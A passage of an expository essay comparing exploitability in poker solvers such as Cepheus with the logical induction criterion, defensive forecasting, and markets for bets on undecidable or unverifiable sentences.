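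The program that solved heads-up limit hold'em, Cepheus, used a variant called CFR+. It resets negative regrets to zero, so that an action with a bad record gets another chance as soon as it starts to do well. Tammelin and colleagues prove that after T rounds of CFR+, neither player can gain more than

2(|I₁| + |I₂|) × L√k / √T

by changing strategy. Here |I₁| and |I₂| are the numbers of information sets of the two players, L is the largest difference between two final payoffs, and k is the largest number of actions at any information set. All of these are known from the rules, so anyone with a target accuracy can calculate a sufficient number of rounds before starting.

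That number can be impractically large. Even after merging situations that differ only in the names of the suits, heads-up limit hold'em has over 10^13 information sets, with up to three actions at each. If L were only one big blind, the formula would still require more than 10^33 rounds to reach an accuracy of 1 mbb/g. At a billion rounds per second, that would take about 4 × 10^16 years, but Cepheus reached this accuracy after 68 days on 4,800 processors.

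The formula therefore proves that the method works, but it is useless for planning a computation of this size. The practical success depended on the researchers being able to calculate the exploitability of their current strategy and stop once it was low enough. So a time bound that seems impractically large need not rule out unexploitability as a standard for belief, if there is some way to check progress.

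### How much a trader can win from the algorithm

The earlier calculation for trader 3, which can win less than $768 on a budget of $5, works for any trader and any budget. Trader k on a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b) instead of 1/256, so its winnings W, counted from day k, when it joins the merged trader, satisfy

W < 3 × 2^(k+b)

in every world that the published proofs have not ruled out. This is a calculation from two lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues prove on the way to their main theorem. It does not cover days before day k, when only the size of its own orders limits what the trader can win.

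For trader 50 on a budget of $10, the limit is 3 × 2^60, or about 3.5 × 10^18 dollars, which is tens of thousands of years of world economic output. Suppose this trader finds a pattern of true sentences that the market keeps pricing at 50 cents. It buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes each sentence within a week. At a profit of 50 cents a day, the trader could continue for 7 × 10^18 days, more than a million times the age of the universe, before reaching the limit.

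The market can make far fewer mistakes if the trader reinvests. When it stakes half of its money on each sentence and waits for the proof before betting again, every win at 50 cents increases its money by half. Starting from $10, it would pass 3.5 × 10^18 dollars on its hundredth win, which is impossible, so the market can make this mistake at most 99 times in a row once the trader has joined. For trader 1,000, also starting from $10, the maximum is about 1,700. The limit in dollars doubles with each place on the list, but the number of mistakes the market can make in a row against a reinvesting trader grows only in proportion to the trader's place.

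A trader's position on the list therefore matters a lot, and the order of the list is arbitrary. If the list contained all programs in order of length, about 10^15 programs of 50 bits would come before any longer program, although 50 bits is only about six characters of text. Most useful strategies are longer than that, and they would have no effect on the market until they joined. A designer could place a few favourite strategies at the top, but the theory does not identify which ones belong there.

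Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the running time of their algorithm is "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. They expect a trade-off between computation per day and the number of days that prices take to settle, but leave the exact trade-off as an open question.

### Why no computer can calculate the waiting time

The price of every theorem in a logical inductor approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable logical inductor, including their own, there is no computable bound on how long this takes. That is, no computable function f takes any sentence and margin of error ε and returns a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem.

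The proof shows that a timetable would let us determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. Suppose the timetable gives day 1,000,000 for a sentence of unknown status and a margin of 1 cent. If the market price is 98 cents on day 1,000,001, the sentence cannot be a theorem, because a theorem would cost more than 99 cents by then.

If the price is above 99 cents, this check doesn't show whether the sentence is a theorem, so the procedure has to continue with smaller margins and later days. Meanwhile, a second search goes through all possible proofs. If the sentence is a theorem, the second search eventually finds a proof, and the price never breaks the timetable. If it is not a theorem, the price must break the timetable for some margin, because the price of an unprovable sentence does not approach $1.

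That last step also relies on the fact that a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence doesn't approach $1. If it did, a trader could sell one share at 99 cents, another at 99.9 cents, another at 99.99 cents and so on. If the sentence were true, the trader would lose 1 cent, then 0.1 cents, then 0.01 cents and so on, or about 1.1 cents in total. But since nobody can prove the sentence, a world in which it is false always remains plausible. The trader would gain almost a dollar per share in that world, so it would exploit the market.

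One of the two searches therefore always ends, and whichever ends first shows whether the sentence is a theorem. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer program can determine this for every sentence of arithmetic, so there can be no timetable.

Because the result reflects a fact about arithmetic, it limits every computable reasoner that eventually comes to believe all the theorems and never becomes certain of anything else. Time bounds are still possible for narrower sets of sentences, such as claims about the digits of π, which a computer can always settle by calculation. Poker has no comparable obstacle because its game tree is finite. A computer can bound the time needed in advance and can also calculate how far a strategy is from being unexploitable.

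### Arbitrary beliefs for any finite time

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor, whatever the new prices are.

To see why, suppose we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, such as a price of zero for "1+1=2", and an efficient trader exploits the altered market. We can then build a trader that exploits the original market. It places no orders for a million days and then copies the first trader's orders. Some of those orders may depend on the nonsense prices, so the new trader's program includes a list of those prices. The list is finite, so the new trader is still efficient. Its winnings differ from the first trader's only by what the first trader won or lost in the first million days,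 which is a fixed amount. If the first trader's winnings are unlimited, the new trader's are too. But no efficient trader can exploit the original market, because it is a logical inductor, so none can exploit the altered market either.

A million days is more than 2,700 years, so the fact that a reasoner is a logical inductor implies nothing about what it will believe during anyone's lifetime.

The algorithm's bound on winnings does not hold in the altered market. If trader 3 buys one share of "1+1=2" every day at a price of zero, it makes nearly a million dollars there, whereas the algorithm keeps its winnings below $768. The criterion accepts both markets, so satisfying it does not guarantee the bound.

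In CFR, the effect of bad early rounds on average regret also shrinks to zero, but at a known rate. If a player plays her first 1,000 rounds badly and then starts regret matching afresh, the bad rounds add at most 1,000 × L to her total regret. After a million rounds, that is at most L/1,000 per round.

### The dispute over guarantees in the limit

A critic posting on a research forum as IAFF User 240 argued that the definition of a logical inductor is too weak to identify good reasoners. The definition covers only whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, not how quickly the market stops its losses. Because the merged trader includes only finitely many traders at a time, we can't tell from the fact that a reasoner is a logical inductor how it is doing against any particular trader on any particular day.

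User 240 compared two ways of solving an equation. Newton's method improves a guess by following the slope of the curve. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, three steps give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, the last of which is within 0.00001 of the answer. Trying every fraction in some arbitrary order will also eventually come as close to the answer as anyone likes. Both methods converge, but User 240 said the second is "just trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria".

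The criterion can also reject a reasoner over a difference that nobody could observe. Suppose the logical induction algorithm stops adding traders after number 10^100. It is then no longer guaranteed to satisfy the criterion, because a later trader may be able to exploit it, but its prices match the original algorithm's until day 10^100. The market that quotes nonsense for a million days still satisfies the criterion.

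*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, criticizes the theory for not providing "effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need". The criticism applies to the algorithm as well as the criterion. Even the limit of 99 mistakes does not show how long the computer must search for each day's prices.

One reply from defenders of logical induction in the forum discussion was that it is unreasonable to require a single deadline for all traders. Suppose a market prices 20 sentences at 50 cents each because it cannot determine which are true. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of bets for or against the sentences, and for each combination there is a trader with those bets written into its program. One of these traders wins all 20 bets without having found a mistake in the market's reasoning. Since more traders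 of this kind can always appear, a sensible bound has to depend on how complicated the trader is. The algorithm's limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) has this form if simpler traders come first in the list.

The defenders also pointed out that theorists often begin with results about the limit. Their main example was Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs that might be generating it, with more weight on shorter programs. No computer can compute it exactly, but researchers have found it useful as a model of ideal prediction. In the defenders' view, logical induction is an existence proof, and practical versions may follow.

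The comparison helps the algorithm more than the criterion. Suppose the program that generates a sequence has a weight of 2^(−100) in Solomonoff's average. The average then gives any stretch of data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true program gives it, so it can fall behind the true program by at most 100 halvings of probability in total, however long the sequence lasts. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a similar bound for a version with access to a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. The expected total gap between this version's predictions and a reference model's never exceeds a fixed constant.

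A predictor that output nonsense for a million days would break such a bound but could still satisfy the logical induction criterion. The algorithm's limit on a reinvesting trader is much closer to Solomonoff's guarantee, because both restrict the total number of serious mistakes without specifying when they occur. But the argument from poker needs support for unexploitability as a standard, and the standard, unlike the algorithm, lacks the bound.

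There is also reason to be less hopeful about logical induction than about most results in the limit. A slow algorithm for an ordinary problem often encourages researchers to look for a faster one, but no algorithm can compute, in general, how long to wait before trusting a price. Any practical successor would have to guarantee something else, such as good prices on a restricted set of sentences or a limit on total mistakes.

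### Forecasters with finite guarantees

Forecasts can sometimes be unexploitable without an infinite wait. *Defensive forecasting*, by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, describes a forecaster who is protected against continuous bets from the first round, and each bet is settled before the next one is made.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) turns this idea into bounds on error. A forecaster faces a fixed list of tests, such as whether her forecasts are too low overall and whether they are too low on Mondays. Her accumulated errors on all the tests are like a position on a map, with zero error at the starting point. Each forecast moves her by at most some distance M. She chooses each forecast so that, whatever the weather, the step points partly back toward the start or, at worst, at right angles to the line back.

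By Pythagoras's theorem, someone who always steps at right angles to the line back to the start is only M√T away from it after T steps of length M. The average error is therefore at most M/√T. If M is 1, it is at most 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts. Regret matching has a bound of the same form, and both belong to a body of work that the mathematician David Blackwell began in 1956.

The forecaster can also do this quickly. By repeatedly halving an interval, she can find a forecast at which a single continuous function equals zero. The work per forecast grows only in proportion to the number of tests, and she doesn't need the brute-force search that logical induction uses.

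In this setting, belief comes close to matching poker because the forecaster knows a finite bound in advance and needs little computation. This is possible because the tests are fixed from the start and the forecaster learns the outcome after every forecast. Neither condition holds for a reasoner who assigns probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic.

But a narrow set of tests can be easy to pass. Suppose the only test compares the average forecast with the proportion of rainy days. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can pass it by starting at 0% and then repeating the previous day's weather, with 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day. The difference between the two averages is then at most 1/T, which is better than the general bound. If rainy and dry days alternate for ten days, starting with rain, she predicts the correct number of rainy days, five, even though her forecast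 is wrong every day.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer also find that this test does not lead to interesting forecasts. Perdomo and Recht stress that such methods are only as good as the baseline they are measured against. If a forecaster is guaranteed to do as well as the best simple formula, but every simple formula predicts badly, her forecasts can be bad too. A finite deadline therefore does little to ensure good forecasts unless the tests are demanding.

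Calibration is more demanding than getting the average right, because it applies to each percentage separately. Perdomo and Recht trace modern work on calibration to a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, and derive a simple randomized method in which the forecaster computes a defensive forecast and rounds it up or down at random to a point on a grid. Over T forecasts, the total error grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes about eight times as many forecasts.

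For a million forecasts rounded to whole percentages, their formula gives a 95% chance that, for every percentage, the number of rainy days differs from the predicted number by at most about 25,400. If the forecaster said "70%" on 500,000 days, it rained on about 65% to 75% of them. If she said it on only 10,000 days, the formula guarantees nothing. As in poker, a method may do much better than its bound.

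Vovk, Takemura and Shafer tested a defensive forecaster on artificial data. For 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, a standard method based on the proportion of ones so far. They then gave it 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell towards zero fairly quickly, then lingered around 50% on the way back up, as they would if the random bits had returned.

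Recent work extends finite guarantees to harder problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses imaginary gamblers, called "calibration bettors", to build an estimator for an agent that must both predict and act. Its bounds hold with high probability after a finite number of rounds. In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025), Hirahara and Nanashima construct an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff induction for sequences that an efficient randomized program can generate. Their theorem depends on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit. They also construct an efficient predictor that performs as well as any other efficient predictor.

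These methods do not replace logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the original criterion, with polynomial-time traders and no deadline. A sequence predictor sees the next symbol soon after predicting it, but a reasoner who bets on a mathematical conjecture may never learn whether she was right.

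## Proofs about payoffs: bets that are never settled

A poker hand ends when a player folds or both players show their cards, and the winner takes the pot under rules both knew beforehand. A bet on a mathematical sentence may never be settled. A sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory's axioms can neither prove nor refute it. In Peano arithmetic, one example is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which means that its axioms never lead to a contradiction. A deductive process that publishes only theorems of Peano arithmetic will never publish this sentence or its negation, so a share in either one will never pay.

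To handle bets that are never settled, logical induction values a trader's shares in every world that the published proofs have not ruled out. A trader can therefore exploit a market without ever collecting money from it.

### Winnings that nobody pays

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, spending $5 in total.

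| World | Value of the shares | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both false | $0 | −$5 |
| Only φ true | $10 | $5 |
| Only ψ true | $10 | $5 |
| Both true | $20 | $15 |

Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the first row is no longer possible and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If it can make the same purchase every day, its net worth grows without limit. It risked only $5 a day for the finite number of days before the proof appeared, so it exploits the market. To prevent this, the market has to raise the two prices until they add up to about $1 or more.

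But nobody ever proves either φ or ψ, so none of these shares ever pays out. Unless the trader can sell them at a higher price, it has spent $5 a day for no return. If we counted only cash, we would conclude that the market was winning.

If shares were valued only by the cash paid for proved sentences, prices would measure provability rather than truth, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. Shares in "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and in its negation would both be worthless, so both prices would fall towards zero, although the laws of probability require them to add up to $1. Valuing shares in worlds avoids this, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in each world, so the pair is always worth $1.

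But this also weakens the link between probability and money. The price someone puts on de Finetti's ticket shows how likely she thinks an event is only if she expects to be paid when it happens. If a ticket can never pay, its cash value is zero whatever she believes. Someone who prices tickets on both an undecidable sentence and its negation at zero violates the laws of probability, but nobody can win money from her because the tickets they get for free never pay.

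Payments cannot correct the price of an undecidable sentence either. The price cannot approach $1, for the same reason that the price of any other unprovable sentence cannot. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar argument, with a trader that buys instead of selling, to show that the price cannot approach $0.

The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" therefore never approaches $1, even though a logical inductor comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail. The axioms allow "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number, and the deductive process never outputs anything that rules them out. In a world with such numbers, one of them could stand for a proof of a contradiction. No payment will ever show whether 60 cents or 95 cents would have been the better price.

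### Why fixed beliefs are exploitable

The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a reasoner whose probabilities never change cannot be a logical inductor, however good those probabilities are. This shows how much the standard depends on winnings from bets that are never settled.

The proof uses a tree of undecidable sentences, which we can think of as claims about an endless string of zeros and ones. The first level has two sentences, "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1". Level m has 2^m sentences, one for each possible sequence of the first m digits, and exactly one of them is true.

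The prices at each level have to add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of every sentence at that level each day. The cheapest sentence at level m therefore costs at most 2^(−m) dollars. Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, so the cheapest costs less than a tenth of a cent and $1 buys at least 1,024 shares of it. (If some sentence that might be true has a price of zero, a trader can exploit the market more simply by taking a free share every day.)

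The trader in the proof works through the whole tree, one sentence a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never has more than $1 at risk. It buys the level 10 sentences from day 1,023 to day 2,046. On one of those days it holds at least 1,024 shares of a sentence that no proof has ruled out, so in some world its net worth is at least $1,023. At level 20 it is over a million dollars. The trader's plausible net worth has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

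The trader sells every share for exactly what it paid, so it never gains any cash, and the reasoner could trade with it forever without losing any.

The result also applies to the limit of a logical inductor's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each of its prices converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. These limiting prices are fixed, so a trader can exploit them, even though the sequence of prices that converges to them passes the test.

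The sequence can pass because its prices are still changing. The trader's method is safe only if it can sell each day's shares for what it paid. If the price tends to fall after the trader buys, the trader repeatedly loses part of its dollar, and its losses may have no limit.

In poker, the limit of self-play is its best result. The average strategies approach an equilibrium, and a player who had the exact equilibrium could use it forever without changing it.

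Exploitability in poker is also measured by average winnings, and the trader in the proof wins nothing on average. Suppose that at level 10 it spends $1 on a sentence priced at 1/1,024 of a dollar. According to the market's own probabilities, it has one chance in 1,024 of ending up $1,023 ahead and 1,023 chances in 1,024 of ending up $1 behind, which averages out to zero. Its bets at later levels are still fair, but with larger possible winnings. A poker player's strategy isn't considered flawed just because an opponent could get lucky.

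The limiting prices would also pass de Finetti's test, since they obey the laws of probability. Here the supposedly weaker criterion is stricter than the rule against Dutch books. The forum post separates two demands within that criterion, that there should be no sure profits, as in the Dutch book argument, and that the market should not price anything far too low if it might be true. Fixed beliefs cannot meet the second demand, which keeps a logical inductor open to theories that nobody has refuted.

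### Repairing the criterion

The original proof contained a small error. It built the tree from statements about the consistency of Peano arithmetic and of stronger theories, and a commenter pointed out that some branches of this tree are impossible. For example, if Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add the axiom that it is consistent, then Peano arithmetic alone must be consistent. A branch that affirms the first claim and denies the second is impossible, so a bet on it is worth nothing, however low its price. The commenter solved this by using sentences that refer to themselves, much as Gödel's unprovable sentence does, so that every branch remains possible.

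The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. The first is to require that the worlds in which the trader's wealth is unlimited have positive total probability under some suitable measure. This is meant to excuse a market that loses only in a world nobody could have singled out. If a program could list all the digits of the string, a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues implies that the limiting prices of its opening segments would stay above some fixed positive level. If that level were a millionth of a dollar, $1 could never buy more than a million shares.

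This change is not enough by itself. Suppose the market treats every digit as a fair coin toss, so that each sentence at level m costs 2^(−m) dollars. In every world, one sentence at each level is true, and the trader holds it for one day. Its net worth therefore reaches $1,023 at level 10 and more than a million dollars at level 20, whichever string is real. Its wealth has no limit in any world, so the worlds where this happens have a total probability of 1 under any measure.

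The second suggestion is to require that the trader's wealth grow towards infinity and stay high. In the example, it only spikes. During the 1,024 days of level 10, the trader is $1 behind on 1,023 days and far ahead on the other.

The same commenter sketched a trader that would defeat this version too. Against the coin-toss prices, it could buy one share of "the first digit is 0" for 50 cents, one of "the first two digits are 0" for 25 cents, one of "the first three digits are 0" for 12.5 cents and so on. It never sells, and it never spends more than $1 in total. If every digit is 0, each new share is worth $1 and the trader's wealth grows forever. Against other fixed prices, the trader has to search for suitable sentences as it goes and sell back any that turn out to be too expensive. The commenter did not prove the details of this search but expected them to be routine.

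Requiring both conditions together protects fixed prices that obey the laws of probability. Every trade at such prices has an average value of zero according to the market's own probabilities. Suppose the trader is never more than $1 behind, but its wealth grows towards infinity in a set of worlds with a total probability of 2%. Then on some day it must be more than $1,000 ahead in at least half of those worlds. Its average net worth that day would be at least 1% of $1,000 minus 99% of $1, or $9.01, but the average has to be zero. This argument doesn't apply to the first trader because it is ahead on different days in different worlds, or to the second because it wins only in a world with zero probability.

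However, using the market's own probabilities as the measure would be too lenient. A trader who bet on a consistent theory could never exploit a market that gave the theory zero probability, because the trader would win only in worlds that also had zero probability.

Defenders of logical induction reply differently, describing unpublished work on a weaker criterion that some fixed prices satisfy. They say that any single method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. They also say that the two criteria are equivalent whenever a computer can calculate the prices.

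Fixed prices cannot work for every deductive process. Suppose one process publishes a sentence A as an axiom and another publishes "not A". The price of A should approach $1 under the first and $0 under the second, and no fixed price can do both. Fixed beliefs can suit a particular process only if they already contain everything it will publish, which would be foreknowledge rather than learning. No computer could calculate the limiting prices of a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic anyway, because anyone who had them could tell which sentences are theorems.

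If the unpublished proof is correct, the result does little to weaken logical induction as a standard for methods of learning. Still, in August 2026, a participant in a forum discussion of Dutch books gave it as a reason for having abandoned logical induction, but wondered whether that had been too hasty. The result also leaves a difference from poker, because researchers can judge a poker strategy as it stands, whereas the logical induction criterion applies to how beliefs change. A set of beliefs that has stopped changing fails the criterion even if there is nothing left to learn.

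### When the price changes the payoff

Some sentences can be settled, but the answer depends on what the reasoner believes. One is the earlier example of why traders' orders have to be continuous, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Any price the market quotes for it is off by at least 50 cents.

In poker, believing that an opponent holds an ace does not put one in his hand. A player's beliefs affect the game only through her actions, and the rules fix the payoff for every combination of cards and actions.

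A logical inductor prices such sentences very close to the threshold. Suppose there is one sentence for each day, and each is true if its own price that day is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 80 cents. For example, the price might be just below 80 cents on four days out of five and just above it on the fifth. A trader who always buys then gains about 20 cents on each of the four days and loses about 80 cents on the fifth, roughly breaking even.

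A trader who could tell the days apart would gain about $1.60 every five days by buying on the first four and selling on the last. The continuity requirement prevents this in logical induction, but it would not stop a human opponent who could read the quoted price to the last digit. Even with the requirement in place, the price is a poor guide to whether any single sentence is true, although anyone who can compute the price precisely enough knows the answer once the day is over.

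Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation where a friend with an accurate brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign a probability below 80% to this very claim. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. The only stable response is to stay so close to 80% that you cannot predict what the scanner will show.

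In the reverse case, a sentence is true exactly when its price is above 50 cents. A price of $1 makes it true and a price of zero makes it false, so both prices are perfectly accurate and no trader can profit from either. A published probability that a bank will fail could work the same way if depositors withdrew their money whenever it was high. Being unexploitable would not help the forecaster choose between a forecast that ruins the bank and one that saves it.

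### Bets about the world

Logical induction can also handle observations. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest letting some of the basic sentences stand for the bits of a webcam image, which the deductive process would output as they arrived. A market could then learn about the camera's surroundings and about mathematics at the same time.

This works well for a bit in an image file, because everyone can agree whether it is 0 or 1. Many ordinary claims are harder to settle. Two people who bet on whether the economy will shrink next year have to agree on what counts as the economy, who will measure it and which estimate to use, since statisticians often revise their figures. A deductive process never withdraws a sentence, so it cannot output the first estimate as true and later correct it. The bettors could agree to use the first official figure, but then they would be betting on what an office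 will announce.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see the same substitution in existing prediction markets, where bets on open-ended questions often amount to bets on whether somebody will prove the claim. They start from two kinds of claim that a market can handle directly. "Bob will die" is verifiable, meaning that events will eventually show it if it is true, so a ticket on it can pay $1 when Bob dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, since events will eventually refute it if it is false. A ticket on that claim can pay $1 immediately, provided the holder returns the money if Bob dies.

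Other claims can be neither proved nor disproved by observation. Suppose time goes on forever, and someone says that her town will have a last rainy day. A dry century would not prove her right, since it might rain the day after, and a rainy day would not prove her wrong, since it might be the last.

Settling such a claim provisionally, using only the cases checked so far and updating the payment as more come in, can fail. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with the claim "there is a number at least as large as every number". The claim is false, but it is true among the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same holds for any other cut-off, so the ticket would be worth $1 every day for ever.

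They also prove that no rule of this kind works for every sentence. Mathematicians classify sentences by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. Stating that a computable series of payments converges to $1 takes only three layers. If the payments always converged to the right answer, every sentence with four layers would be equivalent to one with three, which logicians have proved impossible.

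Their alternative is to settle bets by playing a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. Wherever "there is" appears in the sentence, the Verifier offers a finite list of examples, and wherever "for every" appears, the Falsifier picks a finite list of cases to test. After a fixed number of moves, the players are left with a claim that can be checked, and the winner receives $1.

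In the rain example, the Verifier might name 1 January 2100 as a date after which it will never rain. The Falsifier could reply with every day in 2101, and the players would settle the bet at the end of that year. For the claim about the largest number, if the Verifier names 1,000, the Falsifier names 1,001 and wins.

This makes betting on such questions much more like poker. The players know the rules in advance, each completed game ends after finitely many moves, and money changes hands. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh can therefore define exploitation in terms of an agent's cash instead of its plausible net worth, and they prove that no agent in their framework can exploit the market.

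But the prices no longer track ordinary truth. The price of a sentence approaches $1 if some program can win as the Verifier against every program that plays the Falsifier, and approaches zero if some program can always win as the Falsifier. Some true sentences meet neither condition. For example, for every computer program there is a number of steps within which it stops, if it ever stops. To win, the Verifier would have to name a large enough number for any program the Falsifier chose. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The Falsifier has no sure way to win either. The price of such a sentence still converges, but the theorem does not establish its limit.

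The outcome can also depend on how hard each side is to play. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that in a real market, one side might need a more expensive player, and traders would then pay less for that side even if they thought the sentence just as likely to be true. They suggest a separate market for players to measure this cost and allow for it.

Another advantage of the game over logical induction is that it doesn't take a formal theory for granted. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic treats whatever the axioms prove as settled, and the market never tests whether the axioms deserve that trust. In the game, a formal theory is one guide among others for trading and choosing moves. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like to be able to say that we believe a theory because it makes a lot of money.

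Even the game needs an outcome to check at the end, and some claims never provide one. Their example is "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will directly reveal whether the claim is true, but if it is, other observations become more likely, such as someone finding evidence against Bob or, if he is hired, office supplies going missing. They call the claim a "useful fiction" that summarizes these connections. A market in such claims would first have to decide which ones to include and then find a way to arbitrate bets on them, and they leave both tasks as an open problem.

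## Measurements and match results in poker

Every hand of poker ends with a payment, so researchers can judge a strategy either by calculating how much it would lose to its best response or by having it play many hands and adding up its winnings. The two methods often rank programs differently.

### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

To build Cepheus, Bowling and colleagues had to solve a game with 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Even after they merged equivalent ones, the game had several hundred times as many as the largest simplified version anyone had solved before. CFR would normally need 262 terabytes to store the regrets and probabilities for a game of this size. They rounded the numbers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes, which they spread over the disks of 200 computers. They also divided the game into 110,565 parts, so that a computer could load one part, update it and save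 it before moving on to the next.

Each round of self-play took about an hour. After 1,579 rounds, or 68.5 days, the strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

In 2011, a faster method made it practical to compute a best response in a game as large as hold'em, which researchers had long thought impossible.

The calculation doesn't require knowing the value of the game. Against its best response, Cepheus wins 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer, so the game is worth at least that much to the dealer. When Cepheus is not the dealer, its best response wins 89.7 mbb/g, so the game is worth at most that much to the dealer. If the value is v, Cepheus falls short by v − 87.7 as the dealer and by 89.7 − v in the other seat. The average of the two is (89.7 − 87.7)/2, or about 1 mbb/g, whatever v is. The lower bound of 87.7 is above zero, which proves that the dealer has an advantage, as poker players had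 long believed.

Measuring exploitability also allowed the researchers to use a strategy that the theorem about CFR+ doesn't cover. The theorem gives a bound for an average of the strategies from all rounds. Bowling and colleagues computed an average strategy, found that it was more exploitable than the strategy from the latest round, and discarded it. Cepheus plays the latest strategy instead, and we know that this strategy is nearly unexploitable only because the researchers measured it.

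### A lifetime of play

Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not reveal, with 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect. Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who knows the best response to the program and plays it without a single mistake. She plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

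The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Averaged over this lifetime of 61,320,000 hands, the standard deviation falls to 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 mbb/g. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the opponent needs an edge of 1.64 standard deviations, or about 1.05 mbb/g. The researchers rounded this to a threshold of 1 mbb/g, and Cepheus's exploitability was just below it.

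With an edge of 0.986 mbb/g, the opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead after 70 years, but she would still have about a 6% chance of being behind.

The threshold depends on how long people live and how fast they play. A computer playing a million hands per second would get through the same number of hands in about a minute. The best-response calculation has no such limit because it averages over all possible deals rather than a sample of hands, so it can detect a weakness that no human opponent could confirm by playing.

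### Why match results can hide weaknesses

Before 2011, researchers judged their programs mainly by playing them against each other, and from 2006 they did so at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each year's best programs beat the older ones, so programs seemed to be getting closer to perfect play. When researchers could measure exploitability, they found that top programs with very similar match results differed widely in how exploitable they were.

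Bowling and colleagues later played several of these programs against Cepheus. Hyperborean was the University of Alberta's entry in the competition, and Polaris was the program it built for matches against professionals. All figures are in mbb/g:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
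| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Even these margins of error required long matches. In an ordinary match of 100,000 hands, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 5/√100,000 big blinds, or 31 mbb/g, which is larger than any loss in the table. The researchers ran matches of two million hands and reduced the effect of luck by playing every deal twice, with the programs in opposite seats.

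Hyperborean 2009 was 65% more exploitable than the 2008 version, yet it lost less to Cepheus. Programs of this period solved an "abstraction", a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. The designers of the 2009 version used strategy grafting, which solves the abstraction in separate pieces. This allows the abstraction to be more detailed, but nothing guarantees that the combined strategy is hard to exploit.

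The two losses differ by 3.6 mbb/g. If the matches were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.7, so it is not quite certain that the 2009 version did better. But the results show no sign that it had become so much easier to exploit.

CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its algorithm looked for the strategy that would be least exploitable in the full game. This cut exploitability by about two thirds, from 106 to 37 mbb/g. Both programs lost about the same amount to Cepheus, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

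*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen by separating two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is choosing an action that loses money even against an equilibrium strategy. A frequency mistake is choosing an action that belongs in an equilibrium strategy, but too often or too rarely.

In Tom and John's game, giving up the pot with an ace is a value mistake and costs Tom at least $2 whatever John does. Bluffing with every queen is a frequency mistake. Tom averages 33⅓ cents against John's equilibrium strategy however often he bluffs, so no match against that strategy would reveal the mistake. But if John called every time, Tom would average zero, so his exploitability is 33⅓ cents.

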